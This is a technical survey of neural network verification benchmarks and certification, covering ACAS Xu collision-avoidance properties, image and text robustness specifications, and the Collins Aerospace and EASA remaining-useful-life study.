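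ACAS Xu's function is real, and the people who wrote the properties knew it well. Julian and Kochenderfer, who had developed the networks, co-authored the Reluplex paper, and Kochenderfer had worked on the underlying collision-avoidance logic since at least 2011. The inputs have physical units, and a pilot could understand every requirement, which makes the properties much more meaningful than a robustness property with an arbitrary epsilon. But the system did not have to meet these ten properties before it could fly. The people who wrote them chose them to demonstrate a verifier on a prototype, and dropped an objection when one of the properties failed almost everywhere.

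### From days to seconds

Reluplex took more than ten days of computing time to settle 166 of the 171 combinations of network and property in the table above. Property 6 alone took 50 hours. The size of the input region accounts for some of the difficulty. Property 3 averaged 11 minutes per network, while property 1, whose region is thousands of times larger, averaged 2.7 hours. Katz and colleagues saw the same effect when they tested local robustness around five arbitrary points. At one point, Reluplex needed six seconds to prove that the advisory stays the same within a distance of 0.01, and four hours for a distance of 0.1.

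Reluplex avoided the worst case because it rarely had to split on all 300 ReLUs. After it had split on about 10% of them, the bounds often determined whether each remaining ReLU was active or inactive. Even so, it left four cases of property 1 and one case of property 7 undecided, which showed the limits of what it could solve in practice.

Bunel and colleagues made the next large advance with BaBSB, a branch-and-bound method that splits whichever input it estimates will improve the bound most.

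| Verifier | Instances | Time limit for each | Share settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, in the comparison by Bunel and colleagues | 188 | 2 hours | 79.26% |
| BaBSB, in the same comparison | 188 | 2 hours | 98.40% |
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT, 2026 | 186 | 116 seconds | 100% |
| SuperSimple, 2026 | 186 | 116 seconds | 49.5% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the instances differ slightly and the three leading tools of 2026 ran on graphics processors. Even so, by 2026 the benchmark clearly no longer separated the best verifiers, though it was still somewhat useful for comparing lower-ranked ones. SuperSimple, which never splits a problem into cases, found 38 of the 47 counterexamples but only 54 of the 139 proofs, so most of the properties that hold need more than simple bounds. According to the appendix of Ladner and colleagues, ACT also gave three wrong answers and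 nnenum gave one. Such errors are easier to catch on an old benchmark where several tools agree.

Most of the 47 violations concern behaviour that Katz and colleagues had already accepted, so the total should not be read as a count of safety defects. In 2017 Reluplex found 36 violations, 35 of them of property 2. The other 11 presumably come from the five instances that Reluplex left undecided and the 15 that VNN-COMP added. Katz and colleagues had left some networks out of properties 2, 3 and 4, but VNN-COMP checks the first four properties on all 45 networks. For property 3, the additions are the three networks for which the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are about a minute or more from losing vertical separation. "Clear of conflict" may be a good answer there, although property 3 forbids it. None of this harms the benchmark as a test of verifiers, which only need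 to get the mathematics right.

### From single decisions to whole encounters

Claire Pagetti (2023), who works on the certification of AI in aircraft, describes the intended function of ACAS Xu as keeping the intruder out of the envelope around the own aircraft. None of the ten properties expresses this. Each concerns one evaluation of one network, whereas an encounter can last for minutes, with a new decision every second. Each advisory determines which network is used for the next decision, and both aircraft keep moving in between. A controller could give a defensible turn every second and still cause a collision by alternating between left and right. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues list the cumulative effect of many decisions among the main difficulties. Katz and colleagues were also aware of it, and suggested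 combining Reluplex with a method that models the aircraft's motion.

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to verify the closed loop of networks and moving aircraft. Their method rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before they reach the network. The network can then receive only a finite number of inputs, so the program can run it on each one instead of using the usual kind of verifier. The method needs no relaxation and works the same way for any network size or architecture.

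A grid over every possible encounter would still be too large to search forwards, so Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They took all states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, and divided them into 1,267,200 cells.
2. For each cell, they computed exactly which states one second earlier would lead into it under a given turn.
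3. They ran the networks on the rounded versions of those earlier states, and kept only the ones where a network really would have advised that turn.
4. They repeated this second by second. If no earlier states remained, the cell was unreachable. If the search got back to a state where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, where the system is not yet active, it had found a complete path to a collision.

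The rounding might have produced such a path, so they replayed it with the original networks and exact inputs. If the replay was safe, they made the grid finer and searched again. They proved that this process ends either by proving the rounded system safe or by finding an unsafe encounter in the original one.

Finding an unsafe encounter usually took less than a minute. In one, a fast intruder comes into range and the network advises a turn at once, but the own aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying case, the intruder is approaching from behind and the own aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, but the network turns it back, causing a collision that would not have happened without the system. In a third encounter, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle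 θ jumps from −π to π. These two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

They could prove safety only under narrower conditions. The rounded system is safe if the own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and proving this took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another collision when using the original networks.

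Random simulation would have found only a few of these failures. Developers had used 1.5 million random encounters to assess the original system, and a batch of that size at equal height produced an average of 17 near collisions. In these cases, the own aircraft was typically very slow and the intruder very fast, with average speeds of 133 and 998 feet per second. When the height difference was changing, ten batches produced less than one failure on average. Across 150 million simulations at equal height, the fastest own aircraft in any failure was flying at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a failure at 882 feet per second.

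The collisions are convincing because they occur under assumptions that favour the networks: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the own aircraft follows every advisory immediately. The proof of safety is weaker evidence because it applies to the system with rounding, a version nobody had proposed to install, and checks for collisions only once a second. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so their results do not show whether the compression introduced the failures or the original table also has some of them.

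No system can guarantee that an aircraft will avoid a faster intruder that manoeuvres to hit it, so developers evaluate collision avoidance statistically, by comparing how many near collisions occur with and without the system. A system can reduce near collisions overall and still cause an occasional collision, as in the encounter with the intruder behind. The ten properties express neither this statistical goal nor the absolute goal of preventing every collision.

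### The table as the specification

In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, a team including Airbus engineers objected that the ten properties have no explicit link to the ACAS Xu standard and are not enough for certification. They instead treated the tables as the requirement, because the standard contains them. Pagetti (2022) explains that ACAS Xu was chosen as a case study because the network imitates something for which the right answer is known, which makes it the simplest situation for certification.

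The entries of the table divide the input space into boxes. For each box B, the team required

advisories the network can give in B ⊆ advisories the table gives in B.

The team first tried to prove the condition for each box with DeepPoly, a fast verifier based on bound propagation, and passed the boxes it could not settle to Reluplex and Planet. Where the proof failed, the aircraft keeps the corresponding piece of the table. In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation falls in one of those boxes, and uses the table if it does and the network if it does not. The system takes up far less memory than the full tables, which need 4 gigabytes by the team's count.

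This is arguably a better specification than the ten properties because it comes directly from an approved document, it covers the input space systematically, and a failed proof has a practical consequence. It also takes much more computation to check. The complete space has about 36.8 billion boxes. The team reduced this to 304,000 by fixing both speeds and considering only aircraft at equal height, but the slower verifiers still needed 48 to 63 hours for each set of networks.

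Fixing the speeds is also a limitation, because a proof for one pair of speeds does not cover the others. The Airbus team chose 438 feet per second for the own aircraft and 414 for the intruder, reasoning that this is usually the worst case. Many of the collisions that Bak and Tran found involve very unequal speeds. When they fixed the speeds at similar values, 200 and 185, they proved the rounded system safe in about a minute. Bak and Tran checked for collisions, while the Airbus team checked agreement with the table, so the results do not contradict each other. But a network that copies the table perfectly also copies any dangerous advice in it.

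The team embedded the proofs in a 120-element assurance case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* (2022) develops a similar argument for ACAS Xu, based on an industry standard for machine learning that was still being written. Both are proposals for how certification could work. VNN-COMP's ACAS Xu benchmark includes none of the box-by-box comparisons.

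### Properties with two networks

Two new ACAS Xu benchmarks joined the extended track in 2026, called isomorphic and monotonic ACAS Xu. Both ask about more than one evaluation at a time. The isomorphic benchmark concerns two networks with the same structure. A property of this kind could require, for some tolerance δ, that

for all x in a given region, |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ,

where f might be the original network and g a retrained or compressed one. A monotonicity property compares two inputs to the same network. It could require, for example, that "clear of conflict" never gets a worse score when the intruder is farther away and everything else stays the same.

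Katz and colleagues tried something similar in 2017. To show that small input changes do not alter the scores much anywhere in the input space, they placed two copies of a network side by side. This doubled the number of ReLUs and removed the restriction to a small region, and they succeeded only on small networks. The file format was also an obstacle, because VNN-LIB could not refer to two networks, or to the same network twice, until version 2.0.

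Without a published description of either benchmark, it is unclear who chose the regions and tolerances, or why. Comparing two networks is useful to a developer who retrains a network after finding a defect and wants to know what else has changed. Katz and colleagues planned such retraining after property 8 failed. But agreement between two versions is still a property of single decisions, and two networks that agree everywhere can steer an aircraft into the same collision.

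## Image and text classifiers under small input changes

Engineers could compare an ACAS Xu network with a table of approved answers. No such table exists for photographs, so most image benchmarks specify only local robustness.

### A label and a number

Cordeiro and colleagues trace the interest in robustness to work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found that imperceptible changes could alter the answers of even the most accurate image classifiers. Let x̂ be an image with the correct label c, and let fᵢ(x) be the network's score for label i. The network is locally robust at x̂ if

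for all x, if |xₖ − x̂ₖ| ≤ ε for every k, then f_c(x) > fᵢ(x) for every other label i,

where k runs over all the numbers that make up the image. Researchers call the set of allowed images a ball. Measured this way, by the largest change to any single number (the L∞ norm), it is really a box.

An image file usually stores each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide these values by 255 before the network receives them. An epsilon of 1/255 then allows one step of brightness up or down, so a stored value of 100 can become 99 or 101. The competition's vision-transformer benchmark uses this epsilon on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, which have 3,072 values each. The box around one photograph contains up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, images with whole-number values, which is too many for any computer to test even though a person could hardly tell them apart.

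A script can generate a whole benchmark because the data set already includes the labels. For the traffic-sign benchmark, a script picks three test images for each of three networks and combines each image with five values of epsilon, giving 45 instances.

### What the ball leaves out

Benchmark designers choose epsilon, usually without deriving it from an application's requirements. If epsilon is half the brightness range, the box around every image contains the same uniform grey picture, so no classifier can be robust at two images with different labels. If epsilon is zero, the property only requires the classifier to label the original image correctly. The formula does not determine which value between these two to use.

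A proof also covers only small changes to one known image. The next photograph a car takes will almost certainly lie outside every box in the benchmark, because it would have to match a test photograph to within a few brightness steps at every pixel. Requiring robustness around every possible input does not help, because inputs labeled "dog" border on inputs labeled "cat" somewhere, and a tiny change there flips the label. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a newer variant of robustness that tolerates such flips, but it is more complicated to specify and verify.

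An operator wants a network to behave well on the inputs it will receive in use, which researchers call the data manifold. These are usually a tiny part of the input space, and how a sign classifier responds to random static doesn't matter. But as Cordeiro and colleagues point out, the manifold has no precise mathematical definition in most cases, so researchers approximate it by small regions around known examples. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, call this practice "data as specification".

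Many everyday changes also fall outside the box. Dimming a photograph by 10% lowers a pixel value of 200 to 180, and turning the camera by a few degrees can change a pixel completely. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) accept that small-perturbation properties are useful against malicious attacks, but argue that changes such as weather matter more in many other applications and that simple equations often cannot describe them.

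Behind these objections lies a more general difficulty, which Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. People state requirements about things in the world, while a verifier needs conditions on a network's input numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, show how to cross the gap in an easy case. A car must stay on a road six metres wide in a changing crosswind. Its controller network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's position, p and q, measured from the centre of the road, and returns a change in velocity, v. Given limits on the wind and the sensor error, Daggitt and colleagues proved that the car never leaves the road if, whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre,

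−1.25 < v + 2p − q < 1.25.

The network does not receive metres, however. The program first rescales positions from the range −4 to 4 to the range 0 to 1, so p becomes x₀ = (p + 4)/8 and q becomes x₁ = (q + 4)/8. The verifier therefore has to check that, whenever x₀ and x₁ lie between 0.09375 and 0.90625,

2.75 < v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ < 5.25.

An expert on cars could review the condition in metres but would struggle with the rescaled version. Daggitt and colleagues built a tool, also called Vehicle, that translates between the two automatically, which is possible because the rescaling is a short formula. For a photograph, the corresponding step is a camera turning a scene into pixels, and no formula converts "a stop sign in the snow" into a set of pixel grids.

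### Signs, cameras and slanted digits

Four VNN-COMP benchmarks began with a practical concern about images or text. The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on them, from the appendix of Ladner et al.

| Benchmark | Practical concern | Inputs covered by each property | Holds | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Signs | weather, lighting, hidden or ageing signs | each pixel value changes by at most epsilon | 0 | 36 | 9 |
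| MetaRoom | movement of a robot's camera | each pixel varies over its range during a tiny movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Dist Shift | realistic changes such as weather | slanted digits drawn by a second network | 64 | 8 | 0 |
| safeNLP | chatbots' honesty and medical advice | a box around rewordings of a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |

The traffic-sign benchmark stays closest to ordinary local robustness. In *Benchmarking Local Robustness of High-Accuracy Binary Neural Networks*, Postovan and Erașcu (2023) wanted to help self-driving cars read signs despite bad weather, poor light, ageing and objects in the way. They chose networks whose weights are mostly +1 or −1 because such networks fit on small devices. But their properties are plain boxes with an epsilon of 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15, presumably in brightness steps out of 255. A sticker or a patch of snow changes some pixels a great deal and leaves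 the rest unchanged, so these boxes exclude it. The existing file format could easily express such a patch by letting the pixels inside it take any value and fixing the others.

Ordinary testing on images from other countries gives a better idea of how the networks cope with new surroundings. The largest network, trained on German signs, recognised 96.45% of German test images but only 88.17% of Belgian and 81.50% of Chinese ones, even though Postovan and Erașcu had removed the types of sign that do not occur in the German data. No robustness proof around a German photograph would have revealed that drop. The counterexamples are still useful because they show that the networks can change their answer when no pixel value moves by more than about 6% of the brightness range. The 36 violations are not independent, though, since a counterexample at one epsilon also breaks the property at every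 larger epsilon for the same image and network.

MetaRoom replaces the arbitrary epsilon with a physical quantity, the size of a camera movement. Its networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor object, and its proposers can compute the view from any camera position using dense three-dimensional scans. They let the camera shift along one axis or turn about another, and give the verifier the lowest and highest values that each pixel takes during the movement. An engineer can compare a movement in metres with how much a real robot shakes.

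The movements are extremely small, and the proposers give 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. A robot travelling at half a metre per second covers that distance in 20 microseconds. If the camera's view were 56 degrees wide, each of the image's 56 columns would cover one degree, and a turn of 0.00025 degrees would shift the view by 1/4000 of a column.

Pixel limits probably explain these tiny values. As the camera moves farther, the edge of a dark chair crosses more pixels, and each of those pixels gets the whole range from dark to light. The real movement has one degree of freedom, but the pixel limits let 5,376 values vary independently, so they allow many pictures that no camera position could produce. A proof still covers every real view within the movement, but a counterexample may not be a real view. The proposers' research avoids this problem by treating the movement as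 a single variable, but they simplified this to pixel limits for the competition. Since 99 of the 100 instances have been settled, the benchmark could include larger movements.

Wu and colleagues, whose method is the source of the Dist Shift benchmark, let a second network define the allowed changes. They train a generative model G, a network that produces images, on examples of a change such as fog. It takes the original image x̂ and a short list of numbers z that controls how the change looks. The allowed images are

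S(x̂) = { G(x̂, μ(x̂) + zσ(x̂)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

where two more networks, μ and σ, supply the typical change for that image and its spread. Wu and colleagues join the generator to the classifier and verify the combination over all z of size at most δ. The verifier then varies a few numbers that describe fog instead of thousands of separate pixels. *Toward Certified Robustness* also deals with a technical obstacle. Image generators often end in a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, which the verifiers of the time could not bound tightly. The solution was to start with a loose relaxation and tighten it only around the false counterexamples it produced.

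Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator. If the generator never learned to produce heavy snow, the proof does not cover heavy snow. Even for a well-trained generator, the theoretical result they rely on implies only that, with high probability, some generated image lies within a small distance β of the real one. The real image can therefore fall just outside the verified set, and covering it would also require proving local robustness around every generated image. An advantage of the method is that people can inspect the counterexamples. A realistic image that the classifier gets wrong points to a fault in the classifier, while an unrealistic one shows where the generator needs more training data.

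*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) contrasts this approach with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and bases its answer on the results. Smoothing had already provided guarantees against realistic changes, but these were only probabilistic. Wu and colleagues' guarantee holds with certainty for every image the generator can produce.

Fog and snow motivated the method, but the benchmark is much simpler. Its generator slants handwritten digits. Slanting is among the changes that least need a learned specification, because a formula can describe it exactly by shifting each row of pixels sideways in proportion to its height. Six tools solved all 72 instances in 2026, so harder changes would now be a more informative test.

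### Sentences as points

The embedding gap is widest in the text benchmark safeNLP. The aim is for a chatbot to recognise requests for medical advice and to recognise when someone is asking whether it is human, so that it can answer truthfully, as European law requires. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) note in *NLP Verification* that people can ask whether a chatbot is human in almost endless ways, so a finite test cannot cover them all.

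A small change to a pixel gives another image, but there is no sentence slightly to one side of "Are you a robot?" The benchmark therefore works with embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model assigns to sentences so that similar meanings end up close together. Its proposers build each property in four steps:

1. They take a sentence that belongs to the class, such as a question about whether the chatbot is human.
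2. They make variants by changing characters and words, and by having a language model rephrase the whole sentence.
3. They convert the original and its variants into points with 30 coordinates each.
4. They draw the smallest box around those points and require the classifier to assign every point in it to the class.

Boxes made from rewordings are better justified than boxes of a fixed size. In experiments, Casadio and colleagues found that verifiers could prove the property for more of the boxes made from rewordings, and that these boxes also contained more new rewordings. The gain came partly from their size and partly from their shape. With fixed-size boxes, choosing a smaller size makes verification easier but leaves fewer sentences that anyone might type inside each box.

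Even so, a box in 30 dimensions has more than a billion corners, and almost none of its points correspond to a sentence. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and the embedding can't be reversed to turn those numbers into words. So the 662 violations don't show how many real questions the chatbot would misclassify.

A proof can also mislead if the verified box contains sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues give the example "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which a language model rephrased as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrased sentence no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If its embedding falls inside the box and the property holds, the verifier has proved that the classifier will misclassify it. Casadio and colleagues propose measuring such embedding errors and reporting them alongside the share of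 proved properties.

All 1,080 properties also require the positive answer, so a classifier that called every sentence a question about its identity, or a request for medical advice, would satisfy them all. Such a classifier would be useless as a filter in front of a chatbot, which is one use the proposers suggest. A separate test is needed to measure a classifier's accuracy on sentences that should get the negative answer.

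### Specifications learned from the network

Geng and colleagues look for larger regions by using the network's own internal behaviour. Inputs of the same class tend to switch on similar ReLUs, even when the inputs look very different. A neural activation pattern records this by marking each ReLU as 1 (active), 0 (inactive) or * (either). To learn a pattern for a class, Geng and colleagues run its examples through the network and mark a ReLU as 1 or 0 if nearly all of them agree, for instance 99%. The property to prove is

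for all x, if x matches the pattern of class c, then f_c(x) > fᵢ(x) for every other label i.

A pattern with more stars covers more inputs, but this makes the property harder to prove. The simplest of their algorithms starts with the most detailed pattern and replaces one mark at a time with a star, keeping each star only if a verifier can still prove the property. This takes up to one verifier call per ReLU, so they also developed faster methods based on random sampling and on attacks. When a pattern alone is too broad for the property to be proved, they combine it with a box around an image.

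In one ACAS Xu example, a head-on encounter where the correct class is a weak left turn, boxes around three reference points cover 4.23% of the weak-left region. A pattern learned from the same three points covers 10.61%. A pattern learned from the whole region covers 26.36%, and removing unnecessary marks raises that to 32.43%.

These regions are much larger, but their meaning is less clear. The proof shows only that the network assigns any input matching the pattern to the class, although Geng and colleagues describe such an input as provably belonging to the class. If a network has learned to treat some speed-limit signs as stop signs, a pattern learned from genuine stop signs could cover the misread ones too, and the proof would still succeed. Someone still has to check, independently of the network, which things in the world match the pattern. Scale is also an obstacle, since no verifier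 available to Geng and colleagues could prove the patterns they estimated for VGG-19, a large image classifier.

### The case for local robustness

Local robustness is more precise than these alternatives. Two research groups that use the same image, label and epsilon are verifying the same property, whereas a property based on fog also depends on which generator they used and how they trained it. This makes it straightforward to compare networks with each other and verifiers with each other. Even Geng and colleagues, who consider the usual boxes too restrictive, call them a fair testbed.

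Developers can also train networks for robustness. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a network cannot learn robustness from data alone, because the property concerns inputs that are not in the data. Adversarial training adds the worst perturbations that an attack can find, and certified training uses a verifier's bounds directly. Robustness is losing this advantage over other logical properties, because newer methods can also turn those into training objectives. Casadio and colleagues trained on their boxes of rewordings with good results.

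Robustness is also necessary in many applications. A camera's sensor adds slight noise to every picture, and someone with access to an image file can make changes too small to see. If changing the brightness by one step makes a classifier read a clearly visible stop sign as a speed limit sign, the classifier is not fit for a car, even if it handles snow well. This argument holds only if epsilon is small enough that every image in the box still plainly shows the same thing. It is weaker for a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, where a change of answer may be reasonable.

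Work on local robustness has also carried over to the richer specifications. MetaRoom, Dist Shift and safeNLP all define a bounded region of numbers, representing pixels, degrees of slant or the meaning of a sentence, so the same verifiers can handle all three. For image classifiers, local robustness is most informative when it fails at a small epsilon, because the counterexample is a picture that anyone can inspect. A proof at the same epsilon rules out one kind of failure near one photograph, which is useful evidence but far from enough to approve the classifier for use on the road.

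## Aircraft maintenance: properties from an aerospace company and a regulator

Aircraft parts such as bearings wear out gradually. Replacing them on a fixed schedule means discarding some too early, but waiting for them to fail is expensive and can be dangerous. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, trained neural networks to estimate from sensor readings how much longer a part will last. It proposed these networks as a VNN-COMP benchmark in 2022 and studied the same application with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU. The benchmark has closer ties to certification than any other in the competition.

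### The networks and their properties

Engineers call the estimated quantity "remaining useful life". In the benchmark description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, Collins lists uses from planning inspections on the ground to informing pilots in flight about a component's health. The version Collins studied with EASA is only for ground maintenance, where a mechanic can still inspect a part before the airline relies on the estimate.

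The benchmark contains three convolutional networks, whose early layers apply the same small filters at each position of the input. The input is a window of readings from several sensors at successive moments, 400 to 800 numbers in all, and the output is the estimated life. The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and use only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLUs. Collins trained all three on the same recordings of a component degrading in flight. In *Benchmark*, Kirov and Rollini (2024) thank Eric DeWind and David Larsen for supplying data on worn bearings and for commenting on the properties. The properties therefore received some review from people who knew the application, which most robustness benchmarks lack.

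| Kind of property | Allowed inputs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 2 to 16 readings change by 5% to 40% | The estimate stays close to the original one |
| Monotonicity | Readings shift in one direction by 5% to 20% | The estimate moves in the expected direction |
| If-then | Readings lie anywhere in given ranges | The estimate lies in an expected range |

The robustness and monotonicity properties start from recorded windows in the test data, but in the competition report Collins gives no reason for the percentages. The percentages look like a scale of difficulty, and Collins says that the if-then properties also vary in complexity with the width of their ranges. A requirement taken from operation would be based on the equipment. For example, if a vibration sensor were accurate to within 3%, the estimate should tolerate errors of up to 3% in all of that sensor's readings at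 once. The benchmark's robustness properties allow much larger errors, but in at most 16 readings, no more than 4% of the input.

Kirov and Rollini classify stability and monotonicity as non-functional requirements. They concern how the estimate changes, so a network can meet them without being accurate. For example, a network that output "300 hours" for every bearing would be perfectly stable, and its estimate would never rise as the bearing got worse. Such a network can fail the if-then properties, because they tie particular readings to particular estimates.

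### A monotonicity property step by step

Suppose that a bearing vibrates more as it wears. If the vibration readings go up and everything else stays the same, the estimated life should not go up. Take a recorded window x̂ for which the network estimates 300 hours, and let the last eight vibration readings rise by up to 10%. A reading of 2.0 can then take any value from 2.0 to 2.2. Writing S for the positions of those eight readings, the property is

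for all x, if x̂ₖ ≤ xₖ ≤ 1.1 x̂ₖ for k in S, and xₖ = x̂ₖ for every other k, then f(x) ≤ 300.

The corresponding VNN-LIB file defines a counterexample as a window within these limits whose estimate is above 300. If the verifier finds one, the network predicts a longer life for a bearing that vibrates more. A maintenance engineer could understand that counterexample at once, although the eight readings might have risen in a pattern that no real bearing produces.

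The property is easy to express because the recorded window is fixed. The estimate for that window, 300 hours, can be computed in advance, so the verifier only has to consider one evaluation of the network. However, the property is weaker than true monotonicity. For example, the estimate could fall to 240 hours when all eight readings rise by 5%, then climb back to 290 when they rise by 10%. Every estimate would be below 300, so the property would hold, even though the estimate rises by 50 hours as the vibration gets worse. To rule this out, the verifier has to compare two inputs that can both vary, as in the new monotonic ACAS Xu benchmark.

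In 2026, Collins's 41 properties and three networks made up 62 instances, with an average time limit of just under six minutes. Seven tools solved every instance, probably helped by having few inputs that vary. Collins could make the benchmark harder and more realistic by letting whole sensor channels vary.

### What Collins and EASA tested

Certification engineers have a particular reason to be interested in verifiers, because their usual checks fail for neural networks. For conventional avionics software, they trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, since code that no test reaches may do something nobody intended. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can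 achieve 100% coverage. Nor can anyone trace an individual weight to a requirement. The problem affects their own employers, Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins.

EASA and Collins examined whether formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) could fill the gap, and published the results in April 2023 as ForMuLA ("Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance"). Learning assurance is EASA's term for the planned work that gives confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the training process. According to EASA, the partners reviewed existing methods and their limits, looked for efficient ways to apply them, and identified some that could help an applicant meet EASA's certification objectives.

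The terms can be confusing, because aviation engineers use "robustness" differently from the VNN-COMP community. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, divides the search for unintended behaviour into three questions:

- Generalisation concerns new inputs that lie between the training examples.
- Stability concerns small disturbances around known examples, which verifier researchers call local robustness.
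- Robustness concerns inputs near the limits of the conditions for which engineers designed the system.

Cofer's outline of ForMuLA lists proofs of stability, robustness and monotonicity for the remaining-life estimator, and an assessment of how well the tools scaled. The team checked the data's quality with statistical methods. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concludes that formal methods can be used to assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives.

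That conclusion stops short of endorsing verifiers for certification. EASA says the study recommends no specific tool and mainly explores opportunities from a theoretical perspective. It also says the tools need further development, especially for networks with many inputs. Collins also had an interest in a favourable result. Cofer's slides list "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" as one of the project's aims.

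Another difficulty is that the requirements are global, while verifiers proved local properties. An engineer wants the estimate to be stable for every window of readings the system may encounter. *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2024) replaced that requirement with local properties at the test data points. It combined a method that computes guaranteed bounds with simulations that search for counterexamples, and left for future work how closely the local checks approximate the global requirement.

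The 2026 results show progress on speed, at least for networks of this size. They still cover only local properties, not global ones, because the competition's script also places its properties around test points. EASA passed the findings of ForMuLA to MLEAP, a larger research project by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. EASA lists MLEAP's three test cases as speech recognition for air traffic control, visual maintenance inspection and, once again, ACAS Xu.

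### What the rules require in late 2026

Aviation authorities grade software by the harm its failure could cause, from level A for catastrophic failures down to level E for failures with no effect on safety. They require stricter evidence at higher levels. They usually set objectives and let the applicant propose a "means of compliance", a way of showing that the product meets those objectives, so an authority can accept formal proof without requiring it.

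EASA has published its objectives for machine learning in a series of concept papers. The second issue, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. A verifier could help applicants meet several of its objectives, as Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them. An applicant must show that the network is robust to noise and unusual conditions, and give quantifiable bounds on how well it will perform on new data. If engineers convert the trained network for use on an aircraft, they must show that the conversion has not made its behaviour worse. This last objective matters for proofs because a verifier usually analyses the trained network in a standard file, while the aircraft runs a version adapted to its hardware.

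An applicant can try to satisfy the robustness objective with a formal proof, but can rely on extensive testing instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA is exploring formal methods as an acceptable means of compliance, together with monitors that run during flight and automatic generation of test data.

EASA is also turning its guidance into rules that fit the EU's AI Act. EASA's terms for the project take the second concept paper as the starting point. EASA published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). According to Unmanned Airspace, it sets out a general framework for trustworthy AI, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply that framework to the rules for each area of aviation. EASA (2026) also invited comments until 12 August on a proposed third issue of the concept paper. The details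 may change, since EASA (2026) still called that issue "proposed" in a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur.

The industry standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, is late. SAE International, an American engineering association, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, are writing it together. An older version of EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a publication target of the end of 2025. By August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026, and the committee was still working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot. In June 2026, EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) listed the standard as under development, and EUROCAE now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

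The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also exclude levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that the committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for those levels, and that EASA will not initially accept machine learning at either level.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proceeds one application at a time. Its clearest precedent is another Collins network, which recommends a cruising altitude to pilots and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, where the pilot makes the decision and a bad recommendation does little harm. The company gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating conditions and its training data, along with test results. The two then agreed on a means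 of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved document. Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no formal proof among the evidence.

That fits the plan Cofer set out in 2023. Cofer considered black-box testing of the software enough for level D, with no requirement to look for unintended functions. For small networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs, Cofer thought approval might be possible even at level A if the applicant could justify the absence of unintended behaviour. The applicant could do this with formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing.

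So the authorities are starting with functions where testing is usually enough, and have postponed those where a proof would be most valuable. A company seeking approval in 2026 has little regulatory reason to pay for a formal proof. The FAA may eventually provide such a reason. It worries that ED-324 puts too much emphasis on the development process and too little on evaluating the finished network. It wants applicants to measure characteristics such as sensitivity, the change in output when the input changes, which verifiers are well suited to bounding.

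### Verifiers in industry

Several aerospace companies have nevertheless tried verifiers on their own networks. Cofer describes an analysis of a Boeing collision-avoidance network with Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. The verifier confirmed that the aircraft always turns away from an intruder that flies in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. It also found an unintended behaviour, in which the aircraft failed to turn away from an approaching intruder at the minimum distance. In a related demonstration, a separate monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft and could switch to a conventional backup planner. The team also tested this setup with a deliberately defective network. Such a monitor reduces the need to prove the network correct, because it checks each plan during the flight.

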